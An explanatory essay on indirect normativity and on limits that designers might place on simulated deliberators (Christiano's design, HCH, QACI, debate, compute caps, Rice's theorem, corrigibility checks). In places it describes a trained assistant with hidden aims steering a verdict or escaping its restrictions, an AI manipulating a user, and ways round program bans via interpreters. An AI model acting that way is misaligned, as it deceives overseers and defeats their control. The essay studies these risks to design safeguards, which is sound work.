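# Limits on what simulated deliberators may build

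## Deliberation that defines values, and what its participants could build

Indirect normativity is an approach to choosing the goals of an AI system. The designers describe a process that would work out what is worth valuing, and build the system to adopt whatever that process would conclude. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* entry contrasts the approach with direct specification, in which the designers write out the values themselves, and gives the judgment of a rational agent under idealized conditions as the usual example of such a process.

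Direct specification has a poor reputation because human values are too complicated to state completely, and a capable system that pursues an incomplete goal may sacrifice whatever was left out. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, starts from a different problem, that of taking orders from people as they are now. As *Positive Alignment* (2026) summarizes it, people's present wishes are probably confused, biased and inconsistent, so a superintelligent system should look to what humanity would want if it knew more, were wiser and had longer to think. *Positive Alignment* does not assume that this extrapolation would reach one coherent endpoint, but anyone who relies on indirect normativity is betting that some form of reflection does settle, or at least ends up somewhere good enough.

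Yudkowsky's formula doesn't specify who does the thinking, or with what tools. Some later proposals do, by defining an AI's goal as the result of a hypothetical process in which simulated people reflect for a very long time, often with the help of powerful computers. That process is *idealized deliberation*, the simulated people are the *deliberators*, and their output is the *verdict*. The real AI takes the verdict as its goal and acts in the actual world, outside the process.

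### Three designs

Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) presented an early and very explicit design. To his knowledge, it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

Christiano's design has two mathematical parts. The first, H, is a model of one particular person. Given what she sees on a screen, H returns what she would type. The designers collect data about a real person, such as images of her brain, and define H as the simplest model that fits the data. H is therefore an *emulation*, a program that reproduces a particular person's thinking. The second part, T, is an idealized computer. It could be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, or a version of the programming language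 Python with unlimited memory. T exists only as a definition, so its programs use no real time or hardware, and even one that would take a trillion years on a real computer returns its result to H.

H then types a program, T runs it, the output appears on the screen, and H types again. This continues for as long as the person likes. At the end the process returns a single number, U, and the AI outside aims only to make U as high as possible.

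An AI could raise U, even though a fixed calculation returns it, because the person inside the calculation can study the AI. She can simulate it or reason about it, find out what an AI of that design would do to the world, and set U high if it behaves well and low if it behaves badly. U then depends partly on the AI's conduct, although the AI never sends her a message. This gives her detailed control. She could, for example, set U high only if the AI replaces itself with an agent of a quite different design.

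This approach is attractive because designers who expect to be in a hurry can leave the philosophy to someone with more time. People might also hand over topics other than ethics. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano left open the possibility that they could delegate to an AI even the theory of how a rational agent should choose.

In HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", copies of the person take the place of the unlimited computer. Christiano, in *Humans consulting HCH*, builds it up in two steps. Imagine first a woman with a question-answering machine that perfectly imitates what she herself would reply. That machine is of modest use, since it gives her back her own unaided opinion. Now suppose that the woman whom the machine imitates has such a machine too, and that the woman inside *that* machine has one, and so on without end. In symbols:

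HCH(q) = the answer she would give to question q if she could put further questions to HCH.

The gain comes from dividing the work. If she is asked whether a proposed law is fair, she might ask one copy of herself who would be worse off under it and another what happened under similar laws, then weigh their replies. Each copy can split its question further, until the pieces are small enough for a copy to answer without help. Versions of HCH differ in how freely the copies may exchange messages.

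Christiano considers HCH easy to specify precisely. He calls it his best precise model of a person's enlightened judgment, but also a pretty problematic one. He describes variants that someone could build, in which an algorithm predicts the replies, and these can be no more capable than the algorithm. He also sees a tradeoff in these variants, which recurs with every limit on deliberators. A more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests.

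The third design, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), comes from Tamsin Leake of the research group Orthogonal, who explains it in a dialogue.

1. Before anyone launches the AI, a program writes a very large file of random data on the user's computer. This file is the "question".
2. The user looks at it and, some time later (perhaps a day), saves a second file, the "answer". On the real occasion the question is noise and the content of the answer hardly matters.
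3. The designers launch the AI with a goal that points back to that stretch of time. The goal depends on what the answer file *would* have contained if the question file had held a different text, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.
4. The AI treats that hypothetical answer as a piece of mathematics and acts on whatever it works out to.

The random file contains several gigabytes of noise, which is so unlikely to occur twice that a mathematical description of the universe can use it to pick out this one user at this one moment. Leake points out that an AI that could question a living user would have a reason to manipulate her into whatever reply made its job easiest. The AI cannot influence an interval that lies wholly in its past.

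A day is a short time to settle what an AI should value, but recursion lets the user deliberate for longer. Let Q(q) be the answer the user would have given to the question q. Because the AI treats her answer as mathematics, the answer may itself contain a call to Q. Her first reply might be Q("these are my notes so far ..."), which stands for whatever she would have written had she begun the same day with those notes in front of her. In the second round she remembers nothing of the first, so only the notes carry over. She can call a third round in the same way, and so on, until in some round she marks her answer as final with an agreed phrase.

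In Leake and Persson's formal statement, the final answer is a function that scores every action open to the AI, and the AI picks the action it guesses will score highest. An answer can call one further round, call several at once, or pass the question to another process that the user has described mathematically. QACI therefore allows about as much new machinery as Christiano's proposal, in which H has an unlimited computer.

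### A first week inside

Suppose the person in Christiano's design is a careful woman called Ines. She starts with a screen, a keyboard and T. She knows she may need centuries, so she first programs somewhere to live, with a garden and decent light. These comforts matter because someone who spends years shut in with one hard question may become resentful or ill and give a bad answer out of spite.

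By Tuesday she is lonely and doesn't know enough about ethics. She starts three more copies of herself. She also considers emulating other people, but that is harder because she has no data on them and would have to simulate something like the whole Earth to find them.

On Wednesday the four of them cannot agree on a point of logic, so Ines writes a proof searcher. It checks every string of symbols up to a billion characters long against the rules of proof, stopping at the first that proves the disputed statement or its negation. No real computer could finish this search, but on T it takes a page or two of code, and as far as Ines can tell the result comes back at once.

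By Friday they want help with questions that no proof will settle, such as which moral intuitions to trust, or how to organize ten thousand copies of Ines so that they do not all make the same mistake. Ines sets up a training run that tests a huge number of candidate programs on a long list of questions whose answers the group already agrees on, adjusts the promising ones, and keeps whichever scores best. The winner is patient, articulate and far quicker than any of them. On Sunday they are asking it about most things, including how to build its successor.

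The assistant is the one item in that week that designers of such schemes have reason to fear. Ines selected it for its answers on a test, and a program with aims quite unlike hers could have given the same answers. Such a program could shape the verdict without breaking any rule, by choosing which arguments she reads and in what order, or by drafting the formula she submits. If she had connected it carelessly, it could write the output itself. In QACI, a program that escaped its restrictions on the user's simulated machine could do this by filling in the answer file. In ordinary life, other people can notice and correct the harm done by an adviser with bad aims. Here, the AI outside the simulation takes the verdict as its goal by definition, whatever produced it, and has no separate standard for judging the verdict mistaken. Nobody outside could correct it either, because a capable AI would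 already be acting on the result.

The simulation could also go wrong in ways that don't involve assistants. Ines might change over the centuries into someone whose judgment her earlier self would reject, or she might enjoy her private world so much that she never gets round to the question. Limiting what she may build does little to prevent either, and some limits would make these problems worse, because she has to build any colleagues who might steady her.

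### Why a limit has to be part of the definition

In most versions of these proposals, Ines's week never takes place. The AI outside reasons about how the deliberation would come out instead of running it. Leake's dialogue addresses the objection that no machine could compute such a thing. One character asks whether a particular person in the room is more likely to be thinking about his father or the pope's uncle. Taken literally, the question requires calculating the whole history of the universe up to that moment, yet anyone who knows the man can make a sensible guess. In the same way, an AI might conclude quite early that Ines would not want it to torture people, without simulating even an hour of her life. To help it guess, Leake and Persson would give the AI its own code, large parts of the internet and a full explanation of the plan.

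This might not work. A system with modest initial abilities might be unable to reason usefully about something so abstract, and a stronger one might decide that its guesses were too rough and spend enormous resources calculating more of the process. HCH is also a partial exception, since its practical variants run on real machines. But when the deliberation stays hypothetical, rule-makers have nothing to inspect, no logs to read and nothing to switch off.

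A rule about what Ines may build works only if it is part of the mathematics that defines her situation. The designers could define T so that it returns an error message when she submits a forbidden program, or define the verdict so that it counts only if no forbidden program contributed to it. Leake and Persson already include a small check on the output, which discards any answer that does not evaluate, as mathematics, to a scoring of actions. A rule about assistants would have to be just as explicit, and the designers would have to finish it before the deliberation begins. The participants may then have centuries to find gaps in it.

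Some researchers would let the deliberators decide what they may build, since they will know more than the designers. A designer who wants to settle part of the matter in advance could impose any of four limits. A *compute budget* caps the number of computing steps that the deliberators or their programs may use. A copies-only rule lets the deliberators make more copies of themselves but no other kind of mind. A tools-only rule allows only *verified tools*, which come with a machine-checked proof that they meet a stated specification, or *non-agentic tools*, which answer questions or make predictions but do not choose actions to reach goals of their own. A ban on *open-ended optimizers* forbids any process that searches an unrestricted space for whatever scores highest on some measure and does not stop until it finds the best.

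## Two tests for a limit: what it costs and whether it can be enforced

Any of the four limits might have stopped Ines from building the assistant that her group relied on by Sunday, but most would also have taken away something useful, such as the proof searcher or the extra copies of herself. Anyone choosing among them needs to know how much worse the deliberation gets under a limit, and whether the limit would hold against people who have centuries to find a way round it. A ban on all computers, for example, would be easy to enforce but would make the deliberation worse, because Ines would have to settle ethics with only pencil and paper.

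### A yardstick for cost

The cost of a limit is the *reflective power* it removes. Reflective power is the range of questions the deliberators can settle correctly under a given rule. Nobody knows how to measure this directly. The closest thing to a measure comes from research on debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge who picks the winner. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) studied how far debate could take a judge beyond what she could work out alone. They replaced her with a simple mathematical model and asked which problems the whole arrangement could then solve.

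The stand-in is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. If a question is n symbols long, the number of steps the algorithm takes is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n² is ten thousand, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough definition of a practical method. They sort problems into classes by the time or memory a program needs to solve them, and five of these classes matter here.

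| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions that a program can answer in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| PSPACE | Questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Who wins from this Go position under perfect play, if the game has a cap on moves? |
| EXP | Questions that a program can answer in exponential time | Who wins from this chess position, on a board of any size, with no rule that cuts long games short? |
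| NEXP | Questions where a "yes" has a proof that a program can check in exponential time, although finding the proof may take far longer | A short program describes a network with exponentially many points. Can three colors cover the points so that no linked pair matches? |
| R | All decidable questions: some program always stops with the right answer, with no bound on time or memory | Is this statement about whole numbers true, if it uses addition but not multiplication? |

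Each class contains the ones above it. Some questions lie outside even R, including whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. The comparison assumes that PSPACE is larger than P, as nearly all complexity theorists believe.

Evan Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) generalizes the idea into a definition that also covers methods other than debate. A method *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, a person limited to polynomial time has some strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly. She must know that such a model would be right, but she need not be able to check the answer herself. HCH accesses EXP or even R, depending on what the copies may pass to one another. Hubinger's results are lower bounds, so a method may be stronger than its listed class.

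Without any limit, Ines can in principle answer every question in R, because she can type in a program that solves it and T will run the program to the end. A rule that limited her to PSPACE would prevent her from answering the questions in R that are outside PSPACE.

### Debate as a worked case

T is trustworthy by definition, so Ines can believe the output of a program she understands. She can't assume the same of an assistant she has trained, and debate is a way to get correct answers from systems that nobody trusts.

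Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose the judge can add, subtract and test one number at a time, and wants to know how many primes there are below a million. The true figure is 78,498, but one debater, Alice, claims 78,500. She must also say how many lie below 500,000. If she gives the correct number, 41,538, she commits herself to 36,962 in the upper half. Her opponent, Bob, knows the upper half has 36,960, so he challenges that count. Alice then has to split the upper half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number, which the judge can test. Whenever a total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, so Alice loses if Bob always picks a half with a wrong count, and her best opening move is to give the true total.

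The general result works the same way. Write H(q, x₀, x₁, ...) for the judge's decision on question q after she has heard the statements x₀, x₁ and so on. Alice can win if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ... H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, ...) = yes,

that is, if there is an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge says yes. With no statements at all, the judge can solve only problems in P. With one statement from one adviser she reaches NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. Each further exchange takes her a step higher. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play gives the right answer.

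The judge doesn't have to read much of the debate either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any problem debate can efficiently solve, a judge can decide the answer by inspecting a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They put this at about twenty bits for a question of a million bits. In their construction, one debater writes out an entire calculation, the other points to a single faulty step, and the judge looks only at that step.

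A person with two opposed advisers can answer much harder questions than a person with one, even if she trusts neither. This is encouraging for Ines, but the result assumes that both advisers play perfectly. To get advisers that good, she would have to build very strong optimizers, which one of the four limits forbids.

### How much the yardstick can bear

Irving and colleagues present these results only as analogies, since a real judge isn't a polynomial-time algorithm. A commenter on Hubinger's post said he could solve any logic puzzle of a notoriously hard type if it had fewer than ten clauses, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, although multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as questions get longer, whereas a person's memory and patience are fixed. The mismatch is clear in QACI, where a round might last a day however long the question is.

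Another commenter noted that a problem can be in P without anyone knowing how to solve it. A program that prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs very fast, but mathematicians took more than 350 years before they could write it. Ines could often get round this on an unlimited T by searching through every possible proof. A limit on T would take away this option, among others, and a class label such as P partly hides the loss.

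The assumption of optimal play has caused more trouble in practice. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick standard test which shows that the number is not prime, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false. He would have to find a factor to say which one, and he can't if the number is large enough. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. A debater with unlimited computing power could find the factor and win, but a real one loses despite being right.

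*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. Bob gives each of Alice's ten claims a probability of being true, say 90%, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick one claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and her reward is proportional to his error. Since she can't find the factor either, she gains almost nothing. Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than Alice for this.

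This also puts an honest Alice at a disadvantage, because Bob can cast doubt on good arguments too. She can be sure of winning only with *stable* arguments. An argument is stable if, when each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. For example, if two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies favor it has a ρ of 4. A long deduction in which every step is essential has a large ρ, and much of moral philosophy looks like that. The guarantee of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also covers only questions where both a true "yes" and a true "no" have a reasonably short proof that a person could check, which is thought to be a smaller class than PSPACE. Their original theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026.

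The judge may also be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. Geoffrey Irving, in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), considered a judge who answers some small fraction ε of questions wrongly, without anyone knowing which. He would let Bob overrule the judge on up to that fraction, so that Alice wins only if her argument holds up without those answers. This works for debaters with unlimited power if the fraction is measured over the right collection of questions. But debaters might steer toward strange questions that hardly ever come up in ordinary life and that people nearly always get wrong. Wei Dai objected in a comment that many of the questions that matter have no known right answers, so no experiment could measure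 ε. The reply was that teams with more time and expertise can sometimes supply better answers to compare against.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives a method that lets a person check a long calculation by questioning a single untrusted model, instead of needing two evenly matched systems, one of them truthful. One of the two cases it covers is a calculation whose result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong. The method doesn't help with a question whose answer depends on one contested judgment.

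Many of the questions Ines cares about most are of that kind and have no known complexity class. "Is it worse to let a stranger die than to betray a friend?" doesn't come in versions of length n with agreed answers. Irving and colleagues expected readers to accept that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions, where a person may stick to her first feeling. They also worried about reasoning that depends on concepts nobody can formalize.

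I don't think this makes the yardstick useless.

Much of the work that supports moral judgment, such as checking logic, predicting consequences or looking for contradictions, does have definite answers, and the classes show roughly how much of that work a limit would cut off. They don't measure any other kind of loss. For example, a rule that left T unchanged but barred Ines from having any company would count as no loss, although it might ruin the deliberation.

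### Rules about form and rules about behavior

Whether anyone can enforce a limit depends mostly on what it refers to. A *syntactic limit* concerns a program's text or the resources it uses, such as "no program longer than a million characters" or "no run longer than 10²⁰ steps". T can apply either by counting. A *semantic limit* concerns what a program does or is for, such as "no program that pursues a goal". Designers would usually prefer semantic limits, since length alone doesn't make a program dangerous, but no general procedure can check whether a program satisfies one.

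This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property that depends only on how programs behave and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly report, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof for the rule "no program that pursues a goal" runs as follows.

1. Suppose the designers had a checker that always finishes and correctly reports whether a program pursues a goal.
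2. Choose one program that plainly does pursue a goal, and call it G.
3. Take any other program, P. Write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then runs G.
4. If P eventually stops, the new program goes on to behave like G, so it pursues a goal. If P never stops, the new program never reaches G and does nothing, so it doesn't.
5. The checker's report on the new program therefore reveals whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can reveal this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

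*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a more hostile version, in which a program contains a copy of the checker, runs that copy on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. Ines or her assistant could write such a program if they knew how T's checker worked.

A designer might instead define goal pursuit by a program's internal parts, such as a loop that proposes and scores plans. Rice's theorem doesn't cover a rule about parts, but someone could get past that rule by writing a program that behaves identically without the loop.

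The fact that real computers are finite doesn't help much either. Someone could in principle check a finite machine by going through every possible state, but Melo and colleagues note that this would take a far larger machine, which would also need checking. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) uses a theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot to extend the barrier to the class of all finite machines, and concludes that no method can certify the safety of highly expressive systems infallibly, completely and with manageable resources.

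### Two ways round the theorem

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must handle every program, but designers don't have to allow every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge research center on existential risk, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Anyone can predict what it will do. Similarly, there is no general method for settling every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

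An *allow-list* takes advantage of this by permitting only programs that someone has shown to qualify. Ines submits a program with a proof that it has the required property, and T runs the program only if the proof is valid. Finding the proof may take enormous effort, but checking it is mechanical, so the designers have replaced a semantic rule with a syntactic one. Melo and colleagues suggest starting with a few components that have the property and a few ways of combining them that preserve it, which yields infinitely many acceptable programs.

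T rejects many harmless programs because nobody has a proof for them. Designers must also specify exactly what the proof has to show. Proving that a program sorts a list correctly is routine, but there is no agreed formula for "pursues no goal".

The other way round is a finite step limit. If T stops every program after N steps, anyone can find out what a program does on a given input by running it for N steps. Checking every input of L bits takes 2ᴸ runs, which Melo and colleagues call decidable but intractable. It would be feasible on Ines's unlimited computer, provided the checker is exempt from the limit it enforces.

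A limit on single runs does not cover loops, though. Melo and colleagues observe that a language model with a cap on the length of its reply always stops, but an agent that calls the model in a loop may not, so they propose a counter for the whole system. Ines could build such a loop by hand, saving the output of one run and feeding it into the next for three hundred years. The check also needs a definition of bad behavior, and that definition would have to include a persuasive but false argument, even though the damage happens later, in Ines's mind.

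### Corrigibility, and an exception for short horizons

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) examines both the barrier and the exception for a rule that designers might want, which is that an agent be *corrigible*, or accept correction. Under his definition, a corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't interfere with the off switch or gradually erode human control, builds only successors that do the same, and otherwise does its task.

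Nayebi proved that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent has any chance of ever violating these conditions. The proof resembles Rice's. It uses an agent that does something catastrophic if a certain program stops and otherwise sits idle, so a test for catastrophe would also test whether the program stops. Nayebi describes the proof in *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* as a simple reduction that may already have been folklore.

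He also proved that the problem remains if the agents and the checker can both consult the results of an oversight method such as debate. This result bears on an option available only in a hypothetical deliberation. Because T is a piece of mathematics, its designers could define it to return an error whenever a program would violate corrigibility, without giving a procedure for checking whether it would. The definition is legitimate, but the AI outside would have no general method for working out what T does, so it might be unable to predict the verdict. If the designers let Ines's programs consult T's error messages, they would need a still more powerful definition to check those programs.

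Nayebi sees three practical responses: admit only a restricted class of agents, accept guarantees that hold with high probability, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. He thinks people are unlikely to restrict the agents they build, and he is probably right about the ordinary world. But the designers of a simulated deliberation set the rules of its world, so restricting agents is the most natural response to try there.

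His exception concerns a fixed horizon. If the checker asks only whether an agent violates corrigibility within a certain number of steps, and that number grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the agent's and environment's description, he finds that a randomized test can answer in polynomial time. He calls this a "decidable island". But his formal statement requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero, which sampling can't establish. For example, an agent might misbehave only when a random 100-bit input matches a secret string, and a test that sampled a few million runs would almost certainly miss it. A fast test can show that violations are rare, but to show that there are none, Ines would have to go through every possible run, which she could do on an unlimited T but not under a tight budget.

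The condition on successors matters for any rule about what Ines may build. If T inspects only the programs she submits, she can submit a harmless-looking interpreter, a program that runs other programs, and give it the forbidden program as data. A cap on total steps still works, because the interpreter's steps count toward it, but a ban on particular kinds of program fails unless it also covers whatever the permitted programs run.

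### Who does the enforcing

T can enforce a rule by returning an error message, or the deliberators can enforce it by keeping a promise. Either would be possible in Christiano's design, since Ines controls what she types and the designers control what T does with it.

T applies its rule the same way every time, no matter what arguments anyone makes for an exception. But it needs an exact rule, and it will apply a badly written one, such as a ban that doesn't account for interpreters, indefinitely.

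Ines could promise, in ordinary language, not to build anything that pursues goals of its own, and she would recognize most clear cases without a formal definition. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent her from judging a particular program correctly, or from refusing to build it when she is unsure. She would have trouble with programs she can't understand, and a large trained assistant is likely to be one of them.

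She also has to go on keeping the promise. After two centuries without progress, she may decide that her younger self was too cautious, and one of her copies may decide it sooner. An assistant she has already built, believing it harmless, could give her reasons to think so. The designers would be relying on her character for longer than anyone has ever lived. The safest approach is to ask for a promise only where breaking it would do limited damage, and to have T enforce any rule whose breach could decide the verdict, as far as the designers can state that rule exactly.

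## Limiting computing power

A compute budget is the easiest of the four limits to state exactly, but the designers still have to decide what to count. They could cap the running time of each program, the total computing that the deliberators' tools may use, or the total for the whole deliberation, including the computing that produces the deliberators' thoughts. Ines could build very different things under these three rules.

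### A cut-off for each program

When Christiano published his design in April 2012, he worried that Ines might accidentally run a program that never stopped. T would then never reply, and the process might never return the number that the AI outside is supposed to raise. In an online discussion of the proposal, one reader didn't see the problem, because a user whose program hangs on an ordinary computer kills it and starts again. Christiano answered that she kills it because it has taken more than a few seconds, not because she knows it will never stop. T could have a similar but much longer time limit, so that Ines could run anything that takes less than, say, a million years.

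He would not turn that cut-off into a general rule. He wrote that the person should eventually be able to run "arbitrarily expensive subroutines", and that any rule of the form "stop after N steps" prevents this.

Another reader suggested keeping the cut-off and adding a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any program would ever stop. No real program can do this, but T is only a definition, so it could include the oracle. Each call to the oracle would count as a single step.

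The oracle would undo nearly all of the cut-off's effect. Suppose Ines has a yes-or-no question that would take a trillion years of searching. She writes a program that does the search, stops if the answer is yes, and otherwise loops forever. Instead of running it, she asks the oracle whether it stops, and gets her answer in one step. For a longer output, she asks one such question for each bit. She could use this method to get the code of whichever program scores highest on her test, and so obtain the assistant from her first week without running the search that finds it.

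That suits someone who only wants to prevent a hang, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to limit what Ines builds. The oracle also makes the AI's goal harder to reason about, though the reader who proposed it thought the added difficulty was small compared with what was already there.

Even without an oracle, a cut-off for each program does little to stop Ines. On a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a cut-off of a million years allows about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, roughly sixty times the highest estimate for any AI training run. A much shorter cut-off fails too, because she can spread the training over many runs. To limit what she can build, the cap has to apply to her total computation across all runs.

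### What a thousand years of thought costs

The simplest running total covers everything, people and programs alike. It has to be large enough for the deliberators to do some deliberating. Suppose that emulating one person takes 10¹⁵ operations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so a thousand years of her thinking costs

1,000 × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

AI developers measure training in the same unit, the floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic on two numbers. Many don't publish their totals. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates them from hardware, model size or test scores, and the largest run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic said that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied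 that the statement covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may well have used more.

| Computation | Operations |
|---|---|
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10²⁵ |
| Training GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| **One person thinking for 1,000 years** | **3 × 10²⁵** |
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Training most of the Claude models released in 2026 | 10²⁶ or less |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ |
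| **Ten thousand people thinking for 100 years** | **3 × 10²⁸** |

The EU's threshold is the closest thing in law to a compute budget, although crossing it triggers duties, not a ban. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models over that threshold. Ines alone would cross it after roughly 320 years of thinking. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* recorded in 2024 that a US executive order and a proposed California bill, SB-1047, both used a threshold ten times higher, 10²⁶, and that no known model had reached it. Neither measure survived. Epoch AI dates the first model over 10²⁶, Grok-3, to February 2025.

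A single computing budget that lets one person think for a thousand years also lets her train a large AI model. She could use two-thirds of it to train a model the size of GPT-4 and still have about 350 years left to talk to it. If she ran the ten thousand copies she was considering in her first week, a century of thinking for each would take as much computing power as sixty training runs the size of Grok 4's.

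The comparison is a little unfair to Ines because companies train their models on an enormous quantity of text, and she starts with an empty machine. She and her copies could write some text themselves, or she could use methods that generate their own data. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, learned by playing about five million games against itself. But the rules of Go determine who wins, and ethics has no such rules. She might need more computing than a company would to get an equally capable adviser, and nobody knows how much more.

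### How far the brain estimate can be trusted

The figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. One adds up the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. Another takes a part of the brain that programs can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up the computing they use to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the physics of computation to set an upper bound. He gives most weight to the first method and finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

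More recent estimates are similar. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, still uses 10¹⁵ for a human-level mind. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, within a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, but describes this as a rough unit of comparison, not a claim that this much computing would reproduce a human mind.

Carlsmith asked how much computing is enough to do what a brain can do, and an efficient program might do it with less than a brain emulation needs. But H has to reply as one particular woman would, which may require far more detail. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second for running a human brain emulation, citing a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. There is no working example that could narrow the range. Even for the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, current models can predict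 the activity of the nervous system for only about twenty seconds.

The estimate is uncertain by fifteen orders of magnitude, but most of that range strengthens the conclusion. If emulation takes 10³⁰ operations a second, one second of Ines's thinking uses as much computation as two thousand training runs the size of Grok 4's, so a budget that lets her finish a sentence would also let her train thousands of models that large. Only the low end of the range weakens the conclusion. At 10¹³ operations a second, her thousand years of thinking would take 3 × 10²³ operations, well under the EU's threshold and roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Even then, ten thousand copies of her would use 3 × 10²⁵ operations in ten years, which is above the threshold.

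### Separate meters for people and tools

The designers can avoid the problem by counting the computing steps used by people and tools separately. T could have one special instruction that runs H, the model of Ines. T would count the steps that instruction takes as people's steps and all others as tools' steps. If Ines edits a copy of herself, the result is no longer H, so T treats it as a tool. The separation is imperfect because copies can work through a program's steps by hand, though very slowly.

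The meter for the simulated people should count years of experience. A limit in operations would depend on the estimate of how much computation a brain performs, and on how many operations H needs. Christiano defines H as the *simplest* model that fits the data about Ines, and a simple program can be extremely slow. A limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations could give her a thousand years or less than a second, and the designers might be unable to tell which. "A thousand years of experience, shared among all copies" means the same thing whatever H turns out to be. In QACI, where each round lasts a fixed time, the designers could count rounds.

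The designers have to settle a few details about the tools' computing limit that real regulators can ignore. One step of a Turing machine does much less than one floating-point operation, so the rule must name the machine. It must also cover anything the designers supply at the start. An encyclopedia is harmless in this respect, but the computing used to train a model is already done when Ines receives it, and T would limit only the computing she uses to run it. Simulating her garden also takes computing. If that counted toward the tools' limit, she would have to choose between her surroundings and her calculations, so the designers would do better to provide a standard garden outside the limit. In QACI, the answer file can contain mathematics that someone else has to work out. A cap on the user's own machine would not cover that work, so the rule must also apply to evaluating her answer.

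None of this is hard to write down. Choosing the number is much harder.

### Why a fixed cap weakens

Suppose the designers allow the tools 10²² operations in total. That is a thousandth of the EU's threshold and one fifty-thousandth of Grok 4's training run, so on the first day Ines can't train anything close to a frontier model. The cap restricts her less as she learns, because people keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing.

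The most recent measurements of this track the price of using a model. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that no other transformative technology has become cheaper so quickly. These rates reflect cheaper chips and stronger competition as well as better algorithms, and they provide little direct evidence about training, which the cap is meant to prevent.

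The evidence on training is more anecdotal but supports the same conclusion. If the figures backslashN reported are right, Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models that used at most a fifth of Grok 4's computing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model without being markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, and that some people suspect it lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. backslashN considered this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous systems may soon need less computing than the monitoring would detect. The EU anticipated this problem in the AI Act, which lets the European Commission change its threshold as algorithms improve. A number in the definition of T stays fixed unless the designers also write a rule for changing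 it.

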